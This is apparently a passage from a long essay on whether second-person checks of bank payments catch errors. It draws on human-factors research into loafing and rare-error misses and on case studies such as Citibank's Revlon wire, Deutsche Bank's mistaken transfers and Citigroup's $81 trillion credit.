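Even if independent checks work well, hospitals have trouble getting people to do them. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of whether nurses follow double-checking rules and what might help. At a British children's hospital, nurses double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but they independently recalculated the dose in fewer than a third of cases. A fresh attempt would seem most valuable at that step, since a colleague who only reads the finished answer may accept the same wrong assumption. In New Zealand, some nurses were unsure what "independent" meant. In the Netherlands, the protocol required independent checks, but nurses often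 primed one another.

Zhao and colleagues blame working conditions more than carelessness, citing interruptions, heavy workloads and the difficulty of finding a second nurse. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) reports similar conditions from 230 hours of observation on three English children's wards. The rooms for preparing medicines were often too small for the staff using them. In one, a computer on a trolley took up as much space as a person, so two nurses working together were crowded. It seems unlikely that either would do a calculation there without the other seeing it.

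ISMP recommends requiring fewer independent double-checks and doing them properly. It limits them to selected high-risk drugs and tasks, and tells hospitals to consider barriers and computer alerts first. A bank could similarly reserve full independent checks for unusually large or unfamiliar payments, since it would struggle to have a second person rebuild hundreds of routine wires a day.

### What independence could have done for Citibank

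The team's emails shaped what both reviewers of the Revlon payment expected to see. Removing those emails would have helped, but probably wouldn't have stopped the payment.

If the maker, checker and approver had each worked separately from the original instruction and a blank Flexcube screen, they would have made the same incomplete entry, because they shared the same belief about the PRINCIPAL field. A program comparing the three entries would have found them identical. Citibank would then have had what looked like much stronger evidence that the entry was correct than an email reading "Looks good", and it would still have wired out $894 million.

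Starting from a blank screen might have helped a little. Someone who fills in a form has to decide what to do with every field, so they have more reason to question a field than someone reading a colleague's finished entry. One of the three might have wondered about the FRONT field and opened the manual. But the approver still thought the settings were right the next morning, after the bank had sent the money by mistake.

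Citibank needed a reviewer who had learned the screen from another source, such as the manual, and so would have disagreed with the others about what to enter. A reviewer from another department would not have been enough if that department had learned the same shortcut.

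## How hard a checker looks when errors are rare

Someone who had learned Flexcube from the manual could have seen that the Revlon entry was incomplete, but only by looking at the FRONT and FUND fields. A checker's independence affects whether they can see an error that the maker missed, but they also have to make the effort to look. Even a checker from another department who works from the customer's original order may spend only three seconds on it.

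Social loafing is the tendency to work less hard in a team than alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes early experiments in which people pulled less hard on a rope, and clapped more quietly, when others were doing it with them. Loafing is worse when nobody can tell who contributed what, when the partner is good at the task, and when the partners duplicate each other's work. A checker in a well-run bank duplicates the work of a competent colleague, and the software records who approved the payment but not how carefully they checked it.

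### Sharing a task with a partner

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. One of their three tasks was to monitor an automated system that reported on the state of the plant's reaction chambers. To cross-check a report, they had to click two buttons and read the raw data. Some participants did everything alone. Others believed that the person at the next workstation was monitoring the same system and that only the pair's joint result would count.

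Out of 144 reports, people working alone fully cross-checked 112 on average, while each person in a pair checked 85. At least one partner checked 125 of the reports, 11% more than one person alone, but the difference could have been chance. People working alone checked slightly more as time went on and people in pairs slightly less, so partners together clearly checked more than one person alone only in the first eight minutes or so.

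That experiment measured effort but not missed errors, because the automation never failed. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two later experiments in which it did. People who shared the monitoring and expected only the team to be evaluated found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the partners' combined results were no better than one person's. People who shared the task but expected individual feedback monitored about as carefully as people working alone, and two of them together found more failures than one person working alone.

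A 25% loss from loafing can cancel the benefit of adding a second person, depending on how well people do alone. The table assumes that the partners' misses are statistically independent and that loafing makes each partner find a quarter fewer errors than they would alone.

| One person alone finds | Two people at full effort find | Two people who loaf find |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64% | 51% |
| 60% | 84% | 70% |
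| 80% | 96% | 84% |
| 90% | 99% | 89% |

Loafing does the most relative harm where one person would have done well alone. Swain and Guttmann estimated that routine checks with a written procedure catch roughly 90% of errors. Adding a second checker gains nothing if a lone checker would catch that many and both people relax when paired, but if a lone checker would catch only 40%, the pair still does clearly better even when both loaf.

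Adding checkers could eventually make a team less reliable than one person. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Sagan (2004) in which each added person makes the others about 15% less reliable. Teams of two or three still do better than one person. For example, if one reviewer catches 90% of errors and each extra colleague lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points, two reviewers catch 94% and five catch 83%. Swain and Guttmann assumed only that later checkers add nothing, whereas in this calculation their presence makes the earlier ones less careful. The 15% is an assumption, however, and nobody has measured it in a bank.

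Research on aviation gives a similar result for pairs. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) compared two-person crews with individuals, both using an automated aid. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the aid had failed to report, and just as likely to follow its instructions when other information contradicted them. Training about these errors made people less likely to follow contradicted instructions, but no less likely to miss events. The study did not measure how often people checked the aid, so loafing is only one possible explanation. Both crew members may have trusted the aid, much as Citibank's reviewers shared the same mistaken belief.

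Accountability seems to help, but a manager may not be able to create it by announcing it. In a study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, telling professional pilots that they would have to answer for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, though they may already have been more careful.

### Checking after a colleague has finished

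Unlike the chemical plant partners, who worked side by side, bank reviewers work in turn, and the checker usually sees the maker's result. Cymek and Manzey (2022) tested sequential checking in two experiments, which Cymek summarises. Participants again had three tasks, one of them quality control of chemicals. In one experiment the second person checked independently, and in the other they did a primed check, in which they could see the ratings of a very reliable partner.

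Neither partner slacked off when the second check was independent. When it was primed, the second person checked much less, found fewer defects, and did not put the saved effort into the other two tasks. The first person still did not slack off, perhaps because a partner would see the ratings. In both experiments, two people together still found more defects than one person alone.

Participants in Cymek's 2024 experiments had no competing tasks. They searched 320 images that imitated mammograms for the letter E, which appeared in 10% of the images. People working alone found 40% of the letters. Pairs who checked independently found 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected if their misses were statistically independent.

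To study primed checks, Cymek showed second inspectors marks that supposedly came from their partner but were generated by a script. The script marked the first 240 images correctly, then marked nothing in the last 80, as though a good colleague had become tired, which left nine letters for the second inspector to find. Over the whole experiment, second inspectors spent an average of 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was statistically significant, and part of it may be because first inspectors tried harder when they expected someone to see their work.

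In those last 80 images, second inspectors found about as many letters as people working alone. Their finds combined with those of real first inspectors covered 67% of the letters, close to the 70% that independent pairs found in the same images. So a primed check made people quicker here but reduced detection only slightly.

The experiment could not show what happens when a partner marks something wrongly, because the scripted partner never did. This is the usual problem in payment review, where the checker sees the maker's wrong entry presented as correct. The result is therefore much better evidence of how hard a checker works after seeing a colleague's answer than of whether the checker will believe it.

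Participants in the experiment on primed checks also rated whether they had put in maximum effort, and all three groups averaged 5.89 out of 7. Second inspectors had to work through 40 extra images, which may have raised their rating. Still, a bank would learn little about the quality of its reviews by asking checkers whether they take care.

The experiment most like payment review is by Conte and Jacobs (1997), also summarised by Cymek, in which people checked documents for errors. The second person spent less time on a document and missed more errors when a highly reliable colleague had already reviewed it, but not when the colleague was less reliable. In a study of people inspecting metal parts, second inspectors who were told that their partner was highly experienced did not find fewer flaws, apparently because they could see that the partner was missing a third of them. These results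 suggest that people adjust their effort to the errors they come across, so a bank whose makers rarely make mistakes should expect its checkers to be less careful.

The sequential experiments are a better guide to maker-checker than the side-by-side ones, and their results are more favourable. Loafing made the second person less useful, but having one still helped.

### Why people miss what they seldom see

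Loafing depends on sharing the work with someone else, but people can also miss errors simply because errors are rare. If one payment in 10,000 were wrong, a checker who reviewed 100 a day would receive a wrong payment about once every five months. A checker who approved every payment without reading it would be right 99.99% of the time.

Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity mainly through visual search, in which people look for a target among other items. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when targets were present in half of the trials, but 30% when they were present in only 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This higher miss rate for rare targets is called the low-prevalence effect. Researchers have also found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers, and in drivers looking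 for road hazards, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

People may miss rare targets because they become worse at telling them from other items, or because they want more evidence before reporting one. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate these explanations. When targets were rare, people became much readier to answer "absent", but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The shift towards answering "absent" was about as large in professionals as in novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average shift is probably too high, but its direction was consistent.

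People may miss rare targets partly because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets present in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. This could fit the finding of Caruso and colleagues, because someone who answers "absent" out of habit while thinking about something else will report fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms. In the statistics, that looks as if the person needs more evidence before reporting a target.

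The shift toward fewer queries is also partly reasonable. Suppose a checker catches the one wrong payment in 10,000 but also queries 1% of the correct ones. The checker then raises about 100 needless queries for each real error, and each one delays a customer and annoys a colleague. Learning to raise fewer queries is a sensible response, but it makes the checker less likely to speak up when an amount looks a little odd.

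The effect is hard to remove. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one helped. It placed short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, between long stretches with few targets and no feedback, but it also produced more false alarms. Joint searching didn't help, which seems to conflict with Cymek's results, in which pairs found far more targets than individuals. The difference may be because Cymek's participants searched separately, and a target counted as found if either of them found it.

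Feedback helped in the monitoring experiments, but it can make the low-prevalence effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards answering "absent" when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Participants in Cymek's 2018 study expected to hear afterwards how well they had done individually, which gave them a reason to try. Telling checkers after each payment that they were right to approve it might make them less careful, while periodically telling each checker about the errors they had missed might make them more careful.

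### From the laboratory to the payment desk

None of these experiments involved bank staff or real payments. Most participants in the loafing studies were young people who worked for about an hour, often with a stranger. They also knew someone was watching, which probably made them try harder than they would at work. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, Cymek made this point about a later experiment with a robot partner and called for tests with skilled workers in real workplaces.

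Other differences could make bank reviewers more careful than students. They approve payments under their own names, and a serious miss can end a career. But they get individual feedback only when an error gets through and someone discovers it. On most days nobody can tell a careful approval from a careless one, which is close to the condition in which Cymek's participants loafed.

Errors in payments are also probably much rarer than targets in the laboratory. Most of the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined used rates between 2% and 5%, and few went below 1%. Larger differences in rarity went with larger shifts, so the effect could be stronger at a bank. But a checker seldom gets feedback after every payment, which should weaken the effect. It would be a mistake to apply the 30% miss rate from the laboratory to wires.

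The tasks also differ. A participant looking for the letter E knows what a target looks like. A checker comparing an amount with an order has a fairly similar task, and the experiments are reasonable evidence that such comparisons get worse with boredom and with trust in the maker. They do not help much to explain the Revlon payment, because closer attention would probably not have corrected the team's misunderstanding of the screen. A bank would need to know which kind of error it has before deciding whether its checkers should pay closer attention or learn something new.

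### What a lack of precedent can prove

Judge Furman, who tried the Revlon case, viewed the six-eyes process more favourably. He reasoned that the lack of any precedent for the disaster suggests that the process generally works. Many people would find this persuasive. If three people approve every large payment and the bank has never before lost hundreds of millions of dollars by mistake, the approvals seem to work.

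Measuring how well reviewers catch errors requires knowing how many payments makers entered wrongly and how many of those the reviewers stopped. Measuring how often makers err also requires the total number of payments. Nobody has published these figures. Suppose a bank made a million large payments and wrongly released one. The public would see the same single error whether makers had entered 1,000 payments wrongly and reviewers caught 999, makers had entered ten wrongly and reviewers caught nine, or makers had entered one wrongly and reviewers caught none.

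When makers are accurate, disasters are rare even if checking is poor. Accurate makers are also likely to make checking worse, because checkers relax when a colleague is reliable and miss more errors when errors are rare. So a bank that has gone a long time without a disaster could have excellent checking or almost none.

Because most large payments are correct, a lender who receives one from a bank is usually right to assume that the bank meant to send it. But the rarity of errors is very little evidence of how well reviewers perform on the few payments that are wrong.

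For a failed review to cause a disaster on the scale of Revlon, the amount must also be very large, the money must leave the bank, and some recipients must refuse to return it. An error that passes every approval but doesn't meet all three conditions will probably never become a public precedent. Banks call an error a near miss if they process a wrong amount but recover or reverse all of it.

Citigroup had 13 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2023 and 10 in 2024, almost one a month, according to an internal report seen by the Financial Times, whose article appeared in The Irish Times as *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025). The 2024 cases presumably include the $81 trillion credit, which a payments employee and a second official both missed. The figures leave out smaller errors, and even the $894 million in principal sent to Revlon's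 lenders would have fallen below the threshold.

These figures weaken Furman's premise more than they disprove the conclusion. They show that very large errors reached processing fairly often at the same banking group without becoming disasters. But Furman could not have considered them, because they date from after the ruling. They also count failures without a total for comparison, so the 23 near misses could be what remained after reviewers had stopped thousands of wrong entries, or only a handful. The article did not describe the approvals for each case, and some may have been ledger entries handled by fewer people than a Revlon payment. The fall from 13 to 10 is too small to show that the controls had improved.

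Citigroup may be unusual, since several former regulators and bank risk managers told the Financial Times that near misses above $1 billion were uncommon in the US industry. They were better placed to know than the public, but even regulators lack complete figures because banks do not have to report near misses to them. Outsiders looking for precedents will therefore find mainly the cases that ended in court or leaked to the press.

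Like banks, some other industries trust such checks on thin evidence. In *Check Mate*, a paper on human checking in high-hazard industries, Watson and Sides observe that confidence in two-person and independent checks persists despite a lack of evidence to support it.

A bank could estimate its checkers' performance better than an outsider can, by comparing the number of wrong entries they send back with the number of errors that turn up later through cash breaks and complaints. This would still overstate the share of errors they catch, because it would leave out errors that nobody ever discovers. Some airport checkpoints avoid this problem by using X-ray machines that insert fake threats into images of real bags. The fakes are mainly meant to keep screeners used to finding things, but because the airport knows how many there were, it can also count how many the screeners missed.

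## Amounts that should have looked wrong

In April 2024, two people at Citigroup missed an amount larger than the bank's total assets. This is harder to understand than missing one wrong digit in an account number, which a bored checker could easily do.

A checker can ask whether an amount matches the instruction, whether it is plausible for this customer, and whether it is possible at all. The checker needs the instruction to answer the first question, and needs to know what the customer usually pays or receives to answer the second. A rough idea of how much money the bank has is often enough to answer the third.

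Suppose the manufacturer orders a $2 million payment to its supplier. If the maker types $20 million, the entry doesn't match the order. If the manufacturer itself wrote $20 million by mistake, the entry matches the order, and only someone who knows that the manufacturer has never paid this supplier more than $3 million has a reason to query it. If the maker types $2 quadrillion, the checker can reject the payment without knowing anything about the manufacturer.

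Checking whether an amount is plausible also helps when the maker and checker misread an order in the same way. If both miss a faint decimal point and read $2.0 million as $20 million, they will agree that the entry matches the order, but $20 million will still look odd next to the manufacturer's past payments. Checking whether an amount is possible adds little in theory, since an impossible amount is always implausible too, but almost anyone can do it, including a colleague who has never heard of the customer.

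### A gross figure in place of a net one

In June 2015, a junior member of Deutsche Bank's foreign-exchange sales team mistakenly paid $6 billion to a US hedge fund. The bank got the money back the next day. The employee, whose boss was on holiday, had processed a gross figure instead of a net one, according to *Deutsche Bank accidently paid client €5.3bn*, The Irish Times' reprint of a Financial Times report.

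A bank and a hedge fund may make many trades with each other in a day, after which each owes the other money. They usually net these debts, which means setting them against each other so that one side pays only the difference at the close of trading. Suppose the bank owes the fund $500 million on one trade, while the fund owes the bank $300 million on another and $190 million on a third. The bank should pay 500 − 300 − 190, or $10 million. If an employee sends the gross figure of $500 million, the bank pays 50 times what it owes and is short $490 million until the fund returns it.

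In this example, a checker who looked up the trades in the bank's records would find the gross figure of $500 million and might conclude that the payment was correct. The amount might not seem strange, because it is a normal size for one of this fund's trades. It is strange only as an end-of-day payment, so the checker has to know to compare it with other end-of-day payments.

Nobody has published the net amount that Deutsche Bank should have paid. One source said the trade had "too many zeroes", and Groden (2015) wrote in *This Deutsche Bank worker sent somebody $6 billion by mistake* that the payment was orders of magnitude too large. Someone who knew the fund's usual payments would therefore probably have questioned this one.

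It is unclear whether a second person reviewed the payment. The bank's four-eyes rule applied to every trade. The Financial Times asked why the second person's review had not caught the error, but did not report that a review took place. One guess is that the absent boss normally did the checking and nobody filled in. A colleague may equally have reviewed the payment and seen only a client's name and a large number.

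The account also rests on unnamed sources (two, according to the Irish Examiner's *Deutsche Bank paid hedge fund €6bn 'by mistake'*), and Deutsche Bank declined to comment. Reports differ on where the employee worked, with the Financial Times describing a London-based team and Bloomberg placing the employee in Frankfurt. They are consistent about the payment and its return the next day. But the case is poor evidence about how people review amounts, because a second person may have missed the error or there may never have been a second check.

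### The right number in the wrong currency

In March 2018, Deutsche Bank mistakenly sent €28 billion to its own account at Eurex, a clearing house owned by the exchange company Deutsche Börse. A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller of a derivative and holds collateral from its members in case one of them cannot pay. Banks adjust their collateral as prices move, and this transfer was part of a routine daily adjustment, according to Bloomberg's *'This Was an Operational Error.'* (2018).

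Two months later, the bank's new chief executive, Christian Sewing, told shareholders that the error happened because the payment had been entered in euros instead of yen, according to Bloomberg's *Another Deutsche Bank Error Revealed* (2018). The bank had meant to send 28 billion yen, or about $257 million, according to *Deutsche Bank mistakenly transferred $24 billion in 2014* (Seidenstuecker and Sims, 2018). At the exchange rates in that article, the transfer was nearly 130 times the intended amount.

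Every digit in the entry matched the instruction, but the currency, which is part of the amount, did not. A checker could easily have read all eleven digits carefully and treated the currency code as a label.

Asking whether the amount was plausible would have been more likely to expose the error. The transfer was larger than Deutsche Bank's market value of about €24 billion. It also raised the total collateral at Eurex, the world's fourth-largest clearing house, by more than half, according to Bloomberg's *Deutsche Bank 'fat-finger' flub said to send US$35B to outside account* (2018). A transfer of that size was still possible, because a bank usually controls many times as much money as its shares are worth.

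Public knowledge of the approvals comes mostly from a supervisor's questions. The European Central Bank (ECB) sent Deutsche Bank a questionnaire that asked, among other things, why there had not been two sets of eyes on the transaction, according to a report in the newspaper Handelsblatt cited by Reuters' *ECB asks Deutsche Bank to clarify mistaken $34 billion transfer* (2018). The wording suggests that the ECB believed no second person had reviewed the payment, but it comes from a newspaper's description of a private document, and the ECB declined to comment. In its public statement, Deutsche Bank called the transfer an operational error and did not say who had approved it.

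The bank had made a similar mistake four years earlier. In March 2014 it sent €21 billion to the Australian financial group Macquarie as collateral for a derivatives trade. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that a control requiring at least two people to check transactions of a certain size had also failed. Two people may have seen the amount and accepted it, or the system may have released the payment without a second review.

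After an internal audit of the 2014 error, Deutsche Bank introduced what it called a "bear trap", which subjected payments above a certain size to extra scrutiny. It should have caught the €28 billion payment, according to Bloomberg's source, but it didn't. Public accounts do not explain why, or whether a person or a program was supposed to do the extra scrutiny.

Deutsche Bank said it found the 2018 error within minutes. DW's *Deutsche admits huge unintended transfer* (2018) explained that the bank could cancel the transfer because the money had gone to another of its own accounts, not to a client. The correction may not have been entirely smooth. Bloomberg's source said Eurex held back €4 billion of the bank's funds over the weekend of March 23, but did not make clear whether this was because of the error. The source put the transfer about a week before Easter, which fell on April 1, while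 a spokesman dated it to March 16, according to AFP's *Oops...Deutsche Bank makes 28bn euro transfer in error* (2018).

### Citigroup's $81 trillion credit

In April 2024, Citigroup made a far larger error on a much smaller payment. *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'* (Gandel and Franklin, 2025) gives the fullest account, based on an internal description of the event and two people familiar with it.

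In mid-March, a program that screens for possible sanctions violations blocked four transactions totaling $280 for a customer's escrow account in Brazil. An escrow account holds money for the parties to a deal until they meet agreed conditions. Citigroup soon cleared the transactions, but they remained stuck in its system, and staff could not complete them in the normal way.

Citigroup's technology team told a payments employee to enter the transactions by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The screen's amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the user had to delete before entering an amount, but the employee left them in. A second official assigned to check the transaction also missed the error, and the bank approved the transaction for processing at the start of the next business day. It then credited the customer's account with $81 trillion, about 290 billion times the right amount.

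Ninety minutes after the credit was posted, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and found the error. Citigroup reversed the credit several hours later and told the Federal Reserve and the OCC about it.

The published details don't fully explain the $81 trillion figure. Adding 15 zeros to $280 gives $280 quadrillion, or $2.8 quadrillion if the last two digits are cents. Perhaps the zeros affected only some of the four transactions the employee was entering, or the screen cut off part of the figure. Citigroup did not confirm the dollar amount when Fortune asked, according to *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025).

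The amount was impossible to pay. It was more than 1.5 times the combined market value of the companies in the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, according to Fortune (2025). But the software was only adding a figure to a ledger, which can hold any number that fits in the field.

Citigroup relied on this difference in its defence. It told Estrada that a payment of this size "could not actually have been executed" and that the error was between two of its own ledger accounts. It added that its preventive controls would have stopped any funds from leaving the bank. The bank is surely right that it could not have paid out $81 trillion. Its claim about "any funds" is harder to judge, because a customer with a false balance might try to withdraw $1 million, which Citigroup could easily pay. The bank did not name the controls that would have stopped such a withdrawal, and one preventive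 control, the second official's review, had already failed. The public reports don't show whether the customer could have drawn on the credit at all.

Some customers of Bithumb, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, did sell bitcoin that had been credited to them by mistake, and the price on the exchange plunged. On February 6, 2026, Bithumb meant to pay small cash prizes in won, but an employee entered "BTC", the symbol for bitcoin, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades*. As with Deutsche Bank's yen, only the unit was wrong. Bithumb credited 249 people with 620,000 bitcoin, worth about $40 billion, instead of 620,000 won, worth $423. The exchange took 20 minutes to notice, The National (2026) reported.

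Bithumb held only about 42,000 bitcoin, so anyone who knew its holdings could have seen that the payout was impossible. But no checker seems to have had the chance. According to Financial News (2026), the chief executive, Lee Jae-won, told an inquiry that a system upgrade had left out an existing step requiring several approvals. The case therefore warns of the danger of false ledger entries but provides little evidence of how well people review them.

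### An account number in the amount field

Citigroup's wealth-management business made a similar error in the same month as the $81 trillion credit. An employee handling a transfer to a customer's account pasted the account number into the field for the dollar amount. The resulting figure of about $6 billion was more than a thousand times the intended amount, according to Gillespie (2025), in *Citi's wealth unit reports $6B near miss in same month*.

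The bank found the error on the next business day. The transfer was between internal accounts, which made it less risky than a wire. Managers were still discussing the mistake with their superiors and regulators when they heard about the $81 trillion, and some were somewhat relieved.

A Citigroup employee would have no reason to think $6 billion impossible, since the bank has far more than that. The amount was wrong only for this customer and this transfer. If the review screen showed the account number and the amount together, the same digits would have appeared twice, an obvious clue to the error. But Gillespie's sources did not describe the screen or mention a second reviewer, so the error may have gone through without anyone in a position to notice it.

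### What each question would have caught

Comparing these errors with the Revlon payment shows how much depends on what the reviewer asks.

| Payment | Intended | Entered | Did it match the instruction? | Was it plausible? | Was it possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Bank, 2015 | A net amount, never published | $6 billion | No, but the figure came from real trades | Probably not | Yes |
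| Deutsche Bank, 2018 | 28 billion yen | 28 billion euros | The digits did, the currency did not | No | Yes |
| Citigroup, 2024 | $280 | $81 trillion | No | No | Only as a ledger entry |
| Citigroup wealth unit, 2024 | Less than about $6 million | About $6 billion | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Citibank for Revlon, 2020 | $7.8 million in interest and $894 million in principal | The same amounts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

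Only one of the five amounts was impossible, so a check that rejected only impossible payments would have passed the other four, including the $6 billion sent to a hedge fund. Comparing each entry with its instruction would have exposed every error except Revlon's, provided that the checker read the currency and knew whether to expect a gross or a net figure.

None of the accounts describes someone hitting the wrong digit, although newspapers called some of these "fat-finger" errors. The zeros were already on Citigroup's back-up screen, and the wealth employee pasted in the account number as the amount. Deutsche Bank's $6 billion was a real gross figure, and the digits of its €28 billion were correct. Someone who has to type fifteen zeros has a chance to question the amount, but these employees could produce an enormous figure without typing it.

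The Revlon reviewers, by contrast, expected to see $894 million. If one of them had asked a colleague about the figure, the colleague would have correctly identified it as the outstanding principal and said that, as far as anyone knew, it was going to the wash account. Reviewers might have dismissed an automated warning about large payments for the same reason. To find the error, a reviewer would have had to ask how much money was about to leave the bank.

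### Why someone might approve an impossible number

The evidence doesn't establish whether the second official at Citigroup looked at the $81 trillion before approving it. Gandel and Franklin reported that both employees missed the mistake and that people familiar with the incident blamed an input error and a cumbersome back-up system. They did not report what the second official saw, how long the review took or whether the official had the original order. Any explanation of the approval is therefore conjecture, but at least four seem reasonable.

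The official may not have checked the amount. The $280 payment had been stuck for weeks and the bank had already cleared it of any sanctions problem, so the official may have thought there was little left to check except whether it went through. The experiments on sequential checking make this plausible, since people put less effort into reviewing the work of a reliable colleague. But participants in those experiments were looking for small, hidden targets, and nobody tested whether they would overlook something as conspicuous as a figure in the trillions.

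Or the official may have thought the zeros meant nothing. Computer systems often pad a field with zeros in front of the number, which leave its value unchanged (000000000000280 is still 280), whereas zeros after the number multiply it. On a screen that neither person knew well, both could have taken the zeros for padding, much as the Revlon team misunderstood the PRINCIPAL field. This mistake would be easier to make if the screen showed no commas, because 81000000000000 takes some effort to read as 81 trillion.

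A third possibility is that the official noticed something odd but trusted the software to reject an amount the bank could not pay. Most people have used forms that reject an impossible date, and might reasonably expect the same of a bank's ledger. If so, the official was relying on a limit that did not exist or did not apply to this screen.

The official may also have seen a different number from the one Citigroup posted. If the review screen showed $280 and the program added the zeros afterwards, the official could have checked the amount carefully against the order and still found that it matched. The report that the official "missed" the error makes this less likely, but in an internal account that word could describe anyone who approved a faulty transaction.

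These explanations need different remedies. More attention would help an official who skipped the amount, but not one who saw $280 on the screen. Commas, or the amount in words, would help someone who mistook the zeros for padding. Citigroup could probably tell which explanation is right by recreating the review screen and asking the official what they thought the zeros meant. The bank has since fully automated the process, according to a person who spoke to Gillespie. This removes the awkward screen, whatever the reason for the approval.

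The third employee noticed the error, which two colleagues had missed, while looking at account balances. Someone reading a balance has no particular reason to expect $280, and $81 trillion would be far larger than any other figure on the page. That may explain why this employee noticed it. But Citigroup credited its "detective controls" with finding the error, so a program may have flagged the imbalance first.

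## What the approver sees and what the system will do

The official who missed Citigroup's $81 trillion credit may have seen $280 on the screen. If so, the official approved $280 and the software posted $81 trillion. A reviewer always approves a description of a payment, such as a screen or an email, but the effect on the bank depends on what the software does after the last click.

Suppose the manufacturer wants to pay its supplier $2 million in two instalments. The maker enters $1 million and types 2 in a field labelled "Repeat". The checker reads every field, takes them to mean two instalments of $1 million, as in the order, and approves. But the software counts only the payments after the first one as repeats, so it sends three instalments, and the supplier receives $3 million.

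This screen shows settings, and the checker has to understand the software correctly to work out what they will do. If the screen also showed "This will send $3,000,000 in total to the supplier's account at another bank", the checker would only need to compare that with the customer's order.

An approval covers what the system will do only if the screen shows who will receive the money, how much will go out in total, and whether it will leave the bank. Without those facts, a checker can still authorise a payment but can verify it only by knowing how the program works.

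Stating the effect of a payment instruction also helps when the maker and checker share a mistaken belief. If both misunderstand "Repeat", the total calculated by the program can reveal the mistake because it doesn't depend on their interpretation.

### Whether the interface caused the Revlon error

A summary of the Revlon payment would have shown the bank sending $901.7 million to 315 lenders. The reviewers instead saw settings, which they misunderstood. Some people conclude that the interface caused the error, and they point first to its labels.

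The names FRONT and FUND were unhelpful, but the PRINCIPAL line was misleading. *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan*, a commentary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, describes a screenshot from the court's opinion in which that line pointed to an internal ledger account and included an instruction to overwrite the default settlement. Reading the line carefully would have given an approver more reason to believe that the principal was staying in the bank.

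Flexcube sent payments outside the bank by default. That default is easy to defend, because the opposite one would have delayed a customer's wire whenever a maker forgot to change it. The weakness was that Flexcube accepted a partly completed override without showing an error message.

Finally, the "stop sign" warning presumably appeared for correct entries too, so it could not help anyone spot a wrong one. If these premises are right, a conscientious reviewer could have read everything on the screen and still approved the payment, as the approver's messages the next morning suggest.

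The argument against blaming the interface is that the manual gave the missing information correctly and explicitly. The staff specialized in processing loans, and a bank can reasonably expect specialists to check the manual before making an unusual entry that includes $894 million in principal. Plenty of professional equipment is hard to use without training, and people don't usually blame the equipment when a trained operator skips a written step. Citigroup also called the payment human error, but this is weak evidence because a bank that answers to regulators may prefer that explanation to blaming its systems.

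Nobody appears to have published how often other Citibank staff had used the same override correctly. If many teams had set all three fields for years without trouble, this team's mistake would look like a local lapse. The screen's design would look much worse if others had also set only PRINCIPAL, and somebody had caught the error or the amounts had been small.

Both explanations can be true, because the error needed both a misleading screen and a team that didn't follow the manual. The more useful difference between them is in which remedies we should expect to work.

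If the staff are the main problem, retraining should have a lasting effect. A new screen would do little, because people who skip one written step will probably skip others. If the screen is the main problem, retraining should help the people who attend, but only for a while. The error would return among new staff, among people who seldom use the function, and in departments that never heard about what happened in August 2020. A better screen would protect all of them, including those who never learn what FRONT means.

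The interface explanation seems to make the better prediction here. Entering an exchange of loans as a full repayment was an awkward workaround, and people forget procedures they rarely practise. The team also couldn't have asked for training on it, because nobody on the team knew there was anything to learn. But a bank can retrain people in a week, while replacing a loan system takes years and can introduce new faults, as Bithumb found when an upgrade dropped its approval step. Retraining first makes sense, as long as the bank doesn't treat it as the whole repair.

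### A pop-up with 711 warnings

Adding a warning is cheaper than rebuilding a screen. Citigroup's London trading business already had warnings on May 2, 2022, when a trader who meant to sell $58 million of European shares entered an order for $444 billion.

This was a trade, not a payment. It is good evidence about warnings, because two UK regulators investigated them closely, but not about a second person's review, because the trader both entered and confirmed it. The regulators were the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms.

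According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader was selling a basket (a group of shares traded together) that followed a European index. The order screen accepted either a dollar value or a number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the software created orders in 349 stocks, totaling $444 billion.

The trader then checked the size of the basket in a single field, which normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was unavailable that morning, so the software used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader was expecting 58 million, may have taken the minus sign to mean a sale, and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

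| What the trader saw | What it showed | What was about to happen |
|---|---|---|
| The value field | −58,000,000 | A sale of $444 billion |
| The warning pop-up | 18 of 711 messages, unless the trader scrolled | A sale of $196 billion if the trader overrode the warnings |
| The final confirmation | 291 orders worth about $196 billion | A sale of about $196 billion |

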